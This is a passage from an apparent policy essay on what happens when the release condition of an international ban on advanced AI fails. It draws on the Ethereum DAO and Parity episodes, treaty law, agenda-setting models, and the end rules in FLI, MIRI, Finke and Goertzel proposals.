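Ethereum is an example of a system with automatic enforcement and no agreed authority. Its shared ledger records who owns its currency, ether. Programs called smart contracts move ether without anyone's approval. Thousands of computers hold copies of the ledger, and no company or court can edit it. A past result changes only if the people who run those computers install new software.

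In June 2016, somebody drained about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million, from an investment fund called The DAO. The fund's published terms gave its code precedence over any description in ordinary language, so the withdrawals were arguably legitimate. The code also locked the drained ether for several weeks, which gave everyone a deadline to respond. On July 20, most of the network adopted software that moved the fund's ether to a new contract, from which investors could withdraw their share. Those who refused kept running the old ledger, which became a separate currency called Ethereum Classic.

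The other failure was in wallets written by Parity Technologies. In November 2017, a user destroyed the code the wallets shared, which left about 514,000 ether, worth roughly $150 million, frozen in 587 wallets. The owners still had their keys, but the code needed to use them was gone. In April 2018, Afri Schoedon, who worked for Parity, proposed a change, EIP-999, that would have restored the code. The network never adopted it.

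| | The DAO | Parity wallets |
|---|---|---|
| Ether taken or frozen | About 3.6 million | About 514,000 |
| Share of all ether | About 4% | About 0.5% |
| Support in an informal vote | About 87% | About 39%, with 55% against |
| Result | Ledger changed, network split | Ether stayed frozen |

Neither vote was binding, and the people who took part in either one held only around 5% of all ether. Each coin counted as a vote, so a few rich holders could outweigh thousands of ordinary users.

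In some ways the Parity owners had the better case, because nobody disputed that the money was theirs, and returning it would have taken nothing from anyone else with a claim to it. The DAO's investors, by contrast, were asking the network to take ether from somebody who had followed the code. Opponents of that rescue argued that a ledger was worth little if a majority could rewrite it, and that governments would soon demand changes of their own. They also pointed to a conflict of interest, since several leading Ethereum developers had lent their names to the fund as its "curators". Supporters replied that the ether had been stolen, whatever the code permitted, and that leaving so much of it with a thief might endanger the whole network.

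By 2018 people knew that a rescue could split the network, and Parity said it did not want that. Fewer people had lost money than in 2016, and there was no deadline. A rescue would mainly have helped Polkadot, which owned more than half of the frozen ether and was led by one of the founders of Parity, the company whose code had failed. Opponents asked why these owners deserved help when many other people had lost ether through faulty code. Every other holder also gained very slightly from the freeze, because it made ether scarcer.

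The number of people hurt seems to have mattered more than how clear the mistake was. That is a worrying precedent for a broken release condition, which might at first seriously harm only a few people, such as patients waiting for a treatment that needs the banned technology.

Ethereum's users could change the software, and those who disagreed could leave with their own copy of the ledger. A worldwide ban offers neither option. If half the world recognised one authority and half another, each half could not have its own version of the ban, because a dangerous system trained in one half would threaten the other.

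### What treaty law provides

If a ban is a treaty that doesn't say who decides when a condition fails, a state could turn to Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The article lets a state leave only if an unforeseen change has removed an essential basis of the parties' consent and radically transformed the duties they still have to perform. It doesn't apply to treaties that set boundaries, or to changes that the state caused by breaking its own obligations to the other parties.

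The International Court of Justice applied this rule strictly in a 1997 case about dams on the Danube, which Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed by treaty to build in 1977. Hungary abandoned the project, arguing that the treaty no longer bound it because communism had fallen, the dams no longer made economic sense, and people now knew far more about the environmental damage. The Court held that none of this radically transformed what Hungary had promised to do. It added that the new environmental knowledge was not completely unforeseen, since the treaty had articles that allowed for change. The Court said that states may plead changed circumstances only in exceptional cases, so that treaty relations remain stable.

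A state could argue that a ban on AI training lapsed when the auditors' institute closed, because the state had agreed to a temporary ban, working auditors were an essential basis of its consent, and the closure made a temporary duty permanent. This is a respectable argument, but the other states could reply that the duty not to train certain systems has not changed. Finke thinks Article 62 is more likely to be satisfied if a state outside the agreement gains a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members have.

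The Danube case also suggests that parties to a treaty with a procedure for undefined conditions would find it harder to rely on Article 62 if that procedure failed as well, because they had plainly foreseen that conditions might fail.

The bar is high because a low one would make treaties nearly worthless. Circumstances always change, so any government that regretted a promise could cite some change to escape it. A ban would therefore stay in force by default, with a narrow exception. A state that met the bar could leave or suspend the treaty, but it would have no right to a new release condition. The convention also does not guarantee that a judge will decide. If the other parties object and the matter is not settled within a year, any party to the dispute can take it to a conciliation commission, whose report is not binding. An AI enforcing the ban would need instructions about whose view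 of Article 62 to follow.

### How the reversion outcome shifts power

The decision also depends on the reversion outcome, which is what happens if the resolving authority cannot agree. The economist Thomas Romer and the political scientist Howard Rosenthal analysed this in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). In their model, an official who wants to spend as much as possible proposes a budget, and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to a level fixed in advance. The worse that level is for the voters, the larger the budget they will accept.

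The same reasoning applies to a ban. Let 0 mean that the ban stays complete and 10 mean that everything is released. The deciding voter, whose support is enough to pass a proposal, prefers 5 and dislikes a departure equally in either direction. If r is the reversion outcome, this voter accepts a proposal x (or is at least indifferent) when

|x − 5| ≤ |r − 5|.

If the ban stays complete when people fail to agree, r is 0. That is 5 units from the voter's ideal of 5, so a proposal of 10 is no worse for the voter, and a proposal of 9.9 is slightly better. If failure to agree results in a release of 4, that is only 1 unit from the ideal, so the voter rejects anything above 6.

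| Reversion outcome | What the voter accepts | Result if the proposer wants 10 | Result if the proposer wants 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ban stays) | 0 to 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 to 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 4 to 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 (ban ends) | 0 to 10 | 10 | 0 |

A strict default can help people who want a sweeping release, because a company that drafts the replacement condition can tell moderate voters that the choice is between its proposal and a permanent ban. An open default, where failure to agree ends the ban completely, can help people who want no release. They can propose keeping the whole ban, and moderate voters will accept that rather than see everything released.

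The table also shows that either extreme default gives the proposer everything they want. Under a closed default, a proposer who wants 0 gets it by making no proposal. A designer who worries only about whether the default is open or closed may be neglecting the more important choice of who writes the proposal.

The proposer's advantage depends on several assumptions. If voters can amend the proposal, they can move it to 5, and the advantage disappears. If they can reject it and expect a better one soon, the threat of a permanent ban is somewhat weaker. Voters may also be more afraid of releasing too much than of releasing too little. If each unit above 5 is twice as bad as each unit below, the voter whose only alternative is a complete ban accepts at most 7.5, not 10.

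Requiring a larger majority makes the deciding voter someone more cautious about release. Suppose 0 means keeping the full ban and higher numbers mean more release. Under a closed default, if the deciding voter prefers 2, a proposer can get at most 4, because the voter would rather keep the ban than accept anything higher. If the deciding voter prefers 0, no proposal passes, which is roughly how the whaling ban has lasted.

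Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would write the conditions for relaxing it. The states would have to approve those conditions, and he expects this requirement to prevent conditions that are too lax or too strict. If the states cannot agree, they may extend the agreement for two years or end it. He does not specify what happens if they cannot agree on an extension either, but the agreement would presumably lapse, since it is meant to end after five years. States that feared unrestricted development would then have reason to accept very strict conditions, so the vote might restrain the organisation less than he hopes. Requiring approval from only some of the states, which he suggests might be enough, would make deadlock less likely but give more influence to whoever chose those states.

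### Separating the finding from the replacement

No candidate in the first table does well on every criterion, which is a reason to divide the job. One body could decide whether the condition has failed, and another could decide what replaces it.

Whether a condition has failed is mostly a question of fact. A court could hear evidence and decide whether anybody can still issue a certificate, or whether any qualified auditors remain. Setting a new condition means choosing how much danger to accept and for whose benefit. The member states have a better claim to make that choice, with experts advising them and perhaps a public vote to approve the result. A body that could both declare a failure and set the new condition could declare one whenever it disliked the existing condition, much as the San Francisco Foundation called Beryl Buck's instructions impracticable when it wanted to spend her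 money elsewhere.

The separation also makes capture harder. Suppose a developer has a 20% chance of getting control of any one body. Requiring two bodies to act cuts its chance of lifting the ban improperly from 20% to 4%, if the chances of capture are independent. Assuming independence likely understates the risk, because a state strong enough to influence the court's appointments can probably influence votes as well.

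Splitting the powers between two bodies increases the risk of deadlock. If each body also has a 20% chance of failing to act, the chance that at least one fails is 36%, compared with 20% for a single body. Splitting the powers therefore suits a ban where a mistaken release would be much worse than a long delay, and it makes the reversion outcome matter more.

Who can start the process also matters. Microsoft and OpenAI gave an independent panel a say in whether AGI had been reached, but only OpenAI could make the declaration that started the panel's review. A ban could let any member state, or a large enough number of people, ask the court to examine a condition. The court would need a way to dismiss repeated claims from developers who were simply unhappy with its answer.

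Judges might not separate the question of whether a condition has failed from the question of what should replace it. A court that expected the states to adopt a reckless replacement might refuse to admit that the old condition had failed. The drafters could reduce this temptation by limiting what the states may adopt, for example by requiring any new condition to test for the same danger. The court would still have to decide whether a proposed condition did that, so the two questions would still partly overlap.

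If people have merged with their machines, even deciding whether a condition has failed involves more than establishing facts, because the judges have to consider whether "AI system" still means anything. They could do this without defining the term themselves, by asking several independent panels to classify the same set of training runs. Wide disagreement among informed people would be evidence that the term had failed.

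## Deadlines, reviews and partial release in current proposals

The Statement on Superintelligence, a treaty that exists in two drafts, Finke's five-year agreement and Goertzel's AI Nanny would all ban or delay advanced AI, but they differ widely in how the ban would end. None has a rule for what happens if a release condition becomes undefined. Each still has a default, usually implied by its wording on duration, voting and expiry. Only Goertzel would have an AI enforce the ban. The treaty drafts and Finke rely on governments, and the statement names no enforcer.

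### "Not lifted before"

The Future of Life Institute launched the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025, and plex (2025), in *Statement on Superintelligence*, shared it on a forum on October 22. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reproduces the full text. The one-sentence statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" two conditions hold. One is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed safely and keep the technology under control, and the other is "strong public buy-in".

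Let R mean that the ban has ended, S that there is scientific consensus, and B that there is public buy-in. The statement demands

R → (S ∧ B),

which makes S and B necessary for release but not sufficient. If nobody can tell whether a consensus exists, the ban stays. If the consensus becomes trivial because only one scientist is left in the field, a literal reader may lift the ban but does not have to. This wording fails closed, although that is an inference from its grammar and not a stated rule. The drawback is that nothing in the sentence ever obliges anyone to end the ban.

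The statement also doesn't specify who would judge either condition or what figures would count as "broad" or "strong". In the institute's own poll, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. If a later poll found 64% in favour of release, developers might call that strong buy-in, while opponents might object that 36% of the sample had not agreed and that people in other countries had not been asked.

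Purpose-based repair would also be hard, because the signatories seem to want different things. Hardin quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The historian Yuval Noah Harari calls superintelligence "completely unnecessary". If the consensus condition became undefined, Russell's view would support using another safety test, while Harari's might support keeping the ban.

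The prohibition's scope is less secure than its release condition. Hardin defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. If people merged with their machines, the best humans would become much more capable, and the prohibition would cover fewer and fewer AI systems without anyone lifting it.

Judging a one-sentence statement by the standards of a treaty would be unfair. The institute wanted to show how many people oppose a rush to superintelligence, and its site lists 71,390 signatures. A version that named a judge and a threshold for lifting the ban would probably have attracted fewer signatures.

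### A treaty with no end date

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of superintelligence, has drafted two versions of a treaty. The first, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. MIRI offers it as an illustration for negotiators to improve. Governments would enforce the treaty through inspections, sanctions and, as a last resort, military strikes. A new agency under an Executive Council of 15 governments would set the detailed limits.

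The treaty would last indefinitely and has no release condition. The preamble's aim of preventing superintelligence "under present conditions" suggests that the ban might end, but the preamble gives no test for when. MIRI explains in the annotations that agreeing on how AI development could eventually continue seemed an additional difficult step. No release condition can therefore become undefined, and the ban ends only if governments agree to end it.

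The draft makes that difficult. A third of the members must support even considering an amendment, and a single objection then blocks it. An amendment the Council has recommended takes effect unless a member rejects it within 90 days. A review conference would meet every three years but could not lift the ban on its own. A state could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but this would not free it from the ban, because it would have to surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips, and other states could still attack its facilities if it later tried to build superintelligence.

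The scope is closed as well. The draft defines AI broadly so that researchers cannot avoid the treaty by inventing a new kind. It also limits training to 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP) for a new model and 10²³ for further training of an existing one. Anyone who exceeds these limits without the agency's authorisation is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. An inspector or an enforcing AI would therefore never have to decide what superintelligence is. Counting operations is much easier and remains possible even if people's concepts change.

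The presumption still depends on an agency that somebody could close. If governments stopped funding it, nobody could authorise a run above 10²⁴ operations, so the treaty would fail closed and those runs would stay banned. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, the treaty would fail open. Developers only have to report these runs to the agency, and the draft treats them as approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days. The agency can extend that period by giving notice, but it could not do so once closed.

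### Six votes out of fifteen

The numerical limits are much easier to change than the treaty. The agency's Director-General can change them immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. An urgent change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. The Council first tries to reach a consensus, and if it hasn't done so after 24 hours, it decides by a majority of the members present and voting. Since ten members make a quorum, six votes could be enough.

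The same majority could approve a proposal from the Director-General to loosen the limits. Thresholds can change without an amendment, even though MIRI defends the strict amendment rule as protection against short-term pressure to relax them. The draft also requires a two-thirds vote to exempt one activity, such as medical AI, from the training limit, but only a simple majority to raise the limit for everyone, which looks like an oversight.

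Revising the purpose of an article requires an amendment, so an opponent could argue that a very large increase in the limit amounts to a repeal. The draft does not specify how large an increase would count as one. A court or council could decide this case by case, but an AI enforcing the limit would need an answer before it could determine which votes to obey.

### What MIRI's November paper changes

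The second version appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Governments would still enforce the agreement, but its Executive Council would start with only two members, the United States and China. MIRI's *Summary* adds that the council might never have any others.

The Council acts by consensus, and a change fails if the Council cannot agree on it. This is an explicit fail-closed default for a failed vote. Amendments take effect once the Council agrees, and other states can only make recommendations. Two governments could therefore end the ban for the whole world, and either one could keep it in place.

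Having fewer vetoes greatly reduces the chance of deadlock. Suppose each government independently has a 1% chance of vetoing a sensible amendment. With two governments, the amendment has about a 98% chance of passing. With 190, roughly the membership of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, it has about a 15% chance. The smaller council gains this flexibility by excluding nearly everyone its decisions would affect.

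Scher and colleagues would also stop treating silence as approval for medium-sized runs. American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve each one in writing at the training site. These runs could use only techniques on an approved list. Under this deny-by-default rule, a new technique would be forbidden until somebody added it to the list.

The agreement again has unlimited duration, but the paper discusses what might end it:

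- a strong field of AI alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) with a record of solving problems over several years
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI
- a globally monitored development project that proceeds with caution

World leaders might add other conditions, such as dealing with unemployment or the concentration of power. The paper leaves the details open, and none of these conditions appears in the articles of the agreement. An enforcing AI given only the articles would have no release condition to evaluate.

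Scher and colleagues chose a long halt because nobody knows how hard alignment is. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They argue that leaders could shorten a long halt if that later seemed acceptable. This is reasonable while the two governments agree, but if China concluded that development was safe and the United States did not, the halt would continue. Scher and colleagues also concede that leaders might have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. The agreement might therefore end because it had stopped working, even though the danger had not changed.

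A ban can loosen even when its limits stay the same. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model as capable as one that takes 243 times as many operations now. If the Council could not agree to lower the limit, the ban would loosen without a vote. The drafts restrict research into better training methods partly to prevent this, but if some of that research continued anyway, the fail-closed default would become a fail-open one.

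### Finke's reasons for a deadline

Finke proposes a five-year agreement that would cap the computing power used to train a model. Members would raise the cap gradually as they met successive conditions. He assumes that the NATO countries and China sign, a few less capable states stay out, and nobody has a technical means of stopping another member's training. The main penalty for cheating would be a damaged reputation.

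Finke would leave the release conditions to a new organisation because nobody can yet specify how much safety work is enough. His model is the protection of the ozone layer, where governments committed to research in the Vienna Convention of 1985 and agreed on binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Finke reverses this order because AI moves too fast to wait for limits. Governments would set the limits first and decide later on the rules for relaxing them. The first years would also show how the limits affect safety research.

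Finke rates the possible kinds of condition on four criteria, which he ranks from most to least important: accuracy (whether the condition reflects the real danger), respect for national sovereignty, ease of verification, and precedent.

| Type of condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verification | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
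| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions drafted later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

(His text rates the precedent for having no condition as low, although his table has it as medium.)

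The criteria do not cover whether a condition will keep its meaning. A date would keep its meaning very well. Progress in preparedness, the only type of condition he rates high for accuracy, would probably do so poorly, because it depends on technical terms and on how hard people test. Such a condition might require a capable model that testers cannot trick into producing harmful answers. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent about 3,000 hours on a protected system, and none of them got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A condition based on the first trial would have seemed to be met until more people tested the system.

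He also looked for release conditions in existing treaties.

| Treaty | Duration | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | About 14 years, then until a member gave notice | Japan gave notice, which ended it for everyone |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years at first | Extended indefinitely in 1995; North Korea has left, though many members dispute this |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
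| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | Nobody has left, but members accuse each other of cheating |
| Vienna Convention (1985) and Montreal Protocol (1987) | No end date | Nobody has left |
| START (1991) | 15 years, with five-year extensions | Later agreements replaced it |
| New START (2010) | 10 years, with an extension of up to five | Extended once; Russia suspended its participation; now expired |
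| Paris Agreement (2015) | No end date | The United States left, rejoined and gave notice again |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Unlimited | No nuclear-armed state has joined |

None of these treaties includes a test for ending it once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit clauses mostly cover states that want to leave before then. Drafters of an AI ban can therefore find many deadlines and withdrawal clauses in arms control, but almost no release conditions.

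Finke's deadline applies only if the states cannot agree on conditions. He gives no rule for what happens if they do agree and a term in the conditions becomes undefined a decade later. The cap would presumably stay where it was.

A member could still withdraw with four months' notice. Finke based that figure on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, because he had in mind an outside rival about to catch up. If every capable state joined, he would drop the withdrawal clause. Dropping it would make the agreement more stable but also remove the only way out of a broken condition.

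### What 200 years leaves to chance

Goertzel's AI Nanny would give up power after 200 years, a number he admits is somewhat arbitrary. A machine can measure that time however human concepts change, so the limit doesn't depend on auditors or scientific consensus, and the closure of an institute could not keep the Nanny in power.

The date determines when the Nanny should give up control, but not whether doing so will be safe. The Nanny must hand the world to "a more intelligent AI". Somebody must first build that AI, even though the Nanny restrains its own intelligence and prevents technologies that threaten its goals. If nobody has built a successor in time, the Nanny cannot carry out the mandate. If there are several, Goertzel gives it no way to choose. If people have merged with their machines, there may be no separate AI to receive control. The mandate also does not require the successor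 to be safe, so a Nanny that followed it literally would have to accept a dangerous one if it was the only candidate.

Goertzel is inconsistent about what the deadline means. The Nanny must hand over control "within" 200 years, so it could do so early. But when he imagines people solving the problem after 20 years, he agrees that they would have to wait another 180 and recommends patience. He thinks the wait would be pleasant because the Nanny would be preventing most deaths. If he is wrong, and delay destroys 1% of the remaining benefits each year, waiting 180 years would lose about 84% of them.

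Anyone who wanted to relaunch the Nanny, as he suggests, would have to arrange it before the handover, because the more intelligent AI would be in charge afterwards.

### The defaults side by side

The table lists MIRI's two drafts separately. "Stated" means the proposal contains the rule, and "inferred" means the rule follows from other wording.

| Proposal | Enforcer | Release condition | Default if it fails |
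|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Not named | Scientific consensus and public buy-in | Ban stays (inferred) |
| MIRI's book draft | Governments and a new agency | None | Ban stays (inferred from the unlimited duration); one objection blocks an amendment (stated) |
| MIRI's November paper | Governments, led by the United States and China | None in the articles, several suggested in the commentary | No change without consensus (stated), so the ban stays (inferred) |
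| Finke's agreement | Governments | A new organisation drafts it within five years | If states cannot agree on it, they extend by two years or end the agreement (stated); if it fails later, the cap stays (inferred) |
| Goertzel's AI Nanny | An AI | 200 years, then handover to a more intelligent AI | People might relaunch the Nanny (stated as a suggestion); if no successor exists, it probably stays in control (inferred) |

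### A closed period with a forced decision

A ban could stay in force for a fixed period and then require a decision. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and New START both had such a deadline. Members made the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent, while New START expired. The drafting explains part of the difference. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, members could choose only between extending it indefinitely and extending it for one or more fixed periods. New START allowed a single extension and ended when that ran out.

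If a ban lapses when the parties cannot agree, anyone who wants release can wait. Finke expects developers who are confident the ban will expire to spend its last years preparing, and lobbyists to focus on the expiry date. Developers could stockpile chips and ideas, so the race that resumed the day after the ban ended could be faster than the one it interrupted. Drafters could also restrict preparation, but that would be harder to enforce. If the ban instead continues when the parties cannot agree, its supporters can wait, and the deadline doesn't force a decision.

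Even a small chance of lapsing at each deadline makes a ban unlikely to last over a long period. Suppose a ban must be renewed every five years and each renewal has a 90% chance of success. Its chance of lasting a century, or 20 renewals, is about 12%. If the ban instead continues by default, and members have a 10% chance of voting to end it at each five-yearly review, its chance of lasting a century is the same. The two bans last equally long on average, but the first ends when a negotiation fails, whether or not the danger has passed, while the second ends when enough members decide that it should.

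That favours the second design if a mistaken release cannot be undone, provided that the review can lift the ban. MIRI's three-yearly conferences would not meet that requirement. An extreme reversion outcome gives a lot of power to whoever writes the proposal, so a drafter could also choose a default that gives neither side everything it wants. For example, if the parties missed the deadline, the cap might rise tenfold for one year, under inspection, and then return to its old level. But this is a compromise only if a tenfold rise cannot produce a system that nobody can stop.

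### Releasing a technology in stages

Finke's gradual increases in the cap are a form of staged release. If the condition for the next stage becomes undefined, people keep what the current cap allows, so deadlock does less harm than it would under a complete ban. But more stages also mean more conditions that can become undefined. If each of five conditions has an independent 10% chance of becoming undefined, the chance that at least one does is 41%.

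Raising a cap in small steps helps only if people can detect that systems are becoming dangerous before they are too dangerous to stop. Suppose systems become uncontrollable at 10²⁷ operations. A cap that rises from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ in three steps still reaches that level, as a single increase would, unless tests at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ give a warning. Scher and colleagues doubt that researchers can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear, which weakens the case for relying on such warnings.

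Lowering the cap again isn't enough to reverse a stage, because once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can keep a copy. MIRI counted between 50 and 100 models that had used more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. Since many of these are openly available, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* tries to stop people from modifying them heavily but not from using them. A reversible stage would therefore have to keep each new model inside monitored facilities, which works only if the model cannot escape.

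Permission for each stage could also expire. The annotations mention an option in which new AI chips stop working unless several governments keep approving them. MIRI suggests this to discourage withdrawal from the treaty, but it would also make a release temporary. If the governments missed a deadline or no longer understood the condition, the chips would stop and the ban would return. Opponents of release would then benefit from delay, and any approving government could threaten to shut down hospitals and businesses abroad that had come to depend on the chips.

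### Rules that tighten more easily than they loosen

A council could need fewer votes to tighten a ban than to loosen it, but neither MIRI draft quite does this. The Director-General can tighten a limit alone for 30 days, but after that, tightening and loosening require the same vote. In the November version, either the United States or China could end an emergency restriction by refusing to approve it. This provision fails open in a treaty that otherwise fails closed, because the limit returns to its looser value if the Council reaches no decision.

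A more lopsided rule might let 8 of the 15 members tighten the limit but require 12 to loosen it. The limit would then probably drift slowly towards a total ban. Suppose that each year the council has a 30% chance of lowering the limit tenfold and a 10% chance of raising it tenfold, because political moods change and lowering it takes fewer votes. Over 20 years, the council would on average lower the limit six times and raise it twice, taking it from 10²⁴ operations to 10²⁰, even if the danger had not changed. Sixteen of the chips that MIRI uses as its standard could complete 10²⁰ operations in under two hours.

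The 30-day limit guards against that drift because a restriction imposed by one official lapses unless others support it. But a crisis serious enough to justify the restriction might also stop the Council from meeting. The draft does not stop the Director-General from imposing the same change again on day 31, which would solve that problem but could make a temporary power permanent. Drafters could allow one repeat and then keep the restriction only if the Council had been unable to assemble a quorum.

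A rule that makes a ban harder to loosen than to tighten leaves the ban unchanged if the parties wait, so the side that wants release has to build the larger coalition. That burden is fair if a mistaken release could not be reversed. But the power to tighten the ban quickly would not help after such a release. To rely on that power, a council would have to keep new models in monitored facilities for as long as it might need to reverse its decision.
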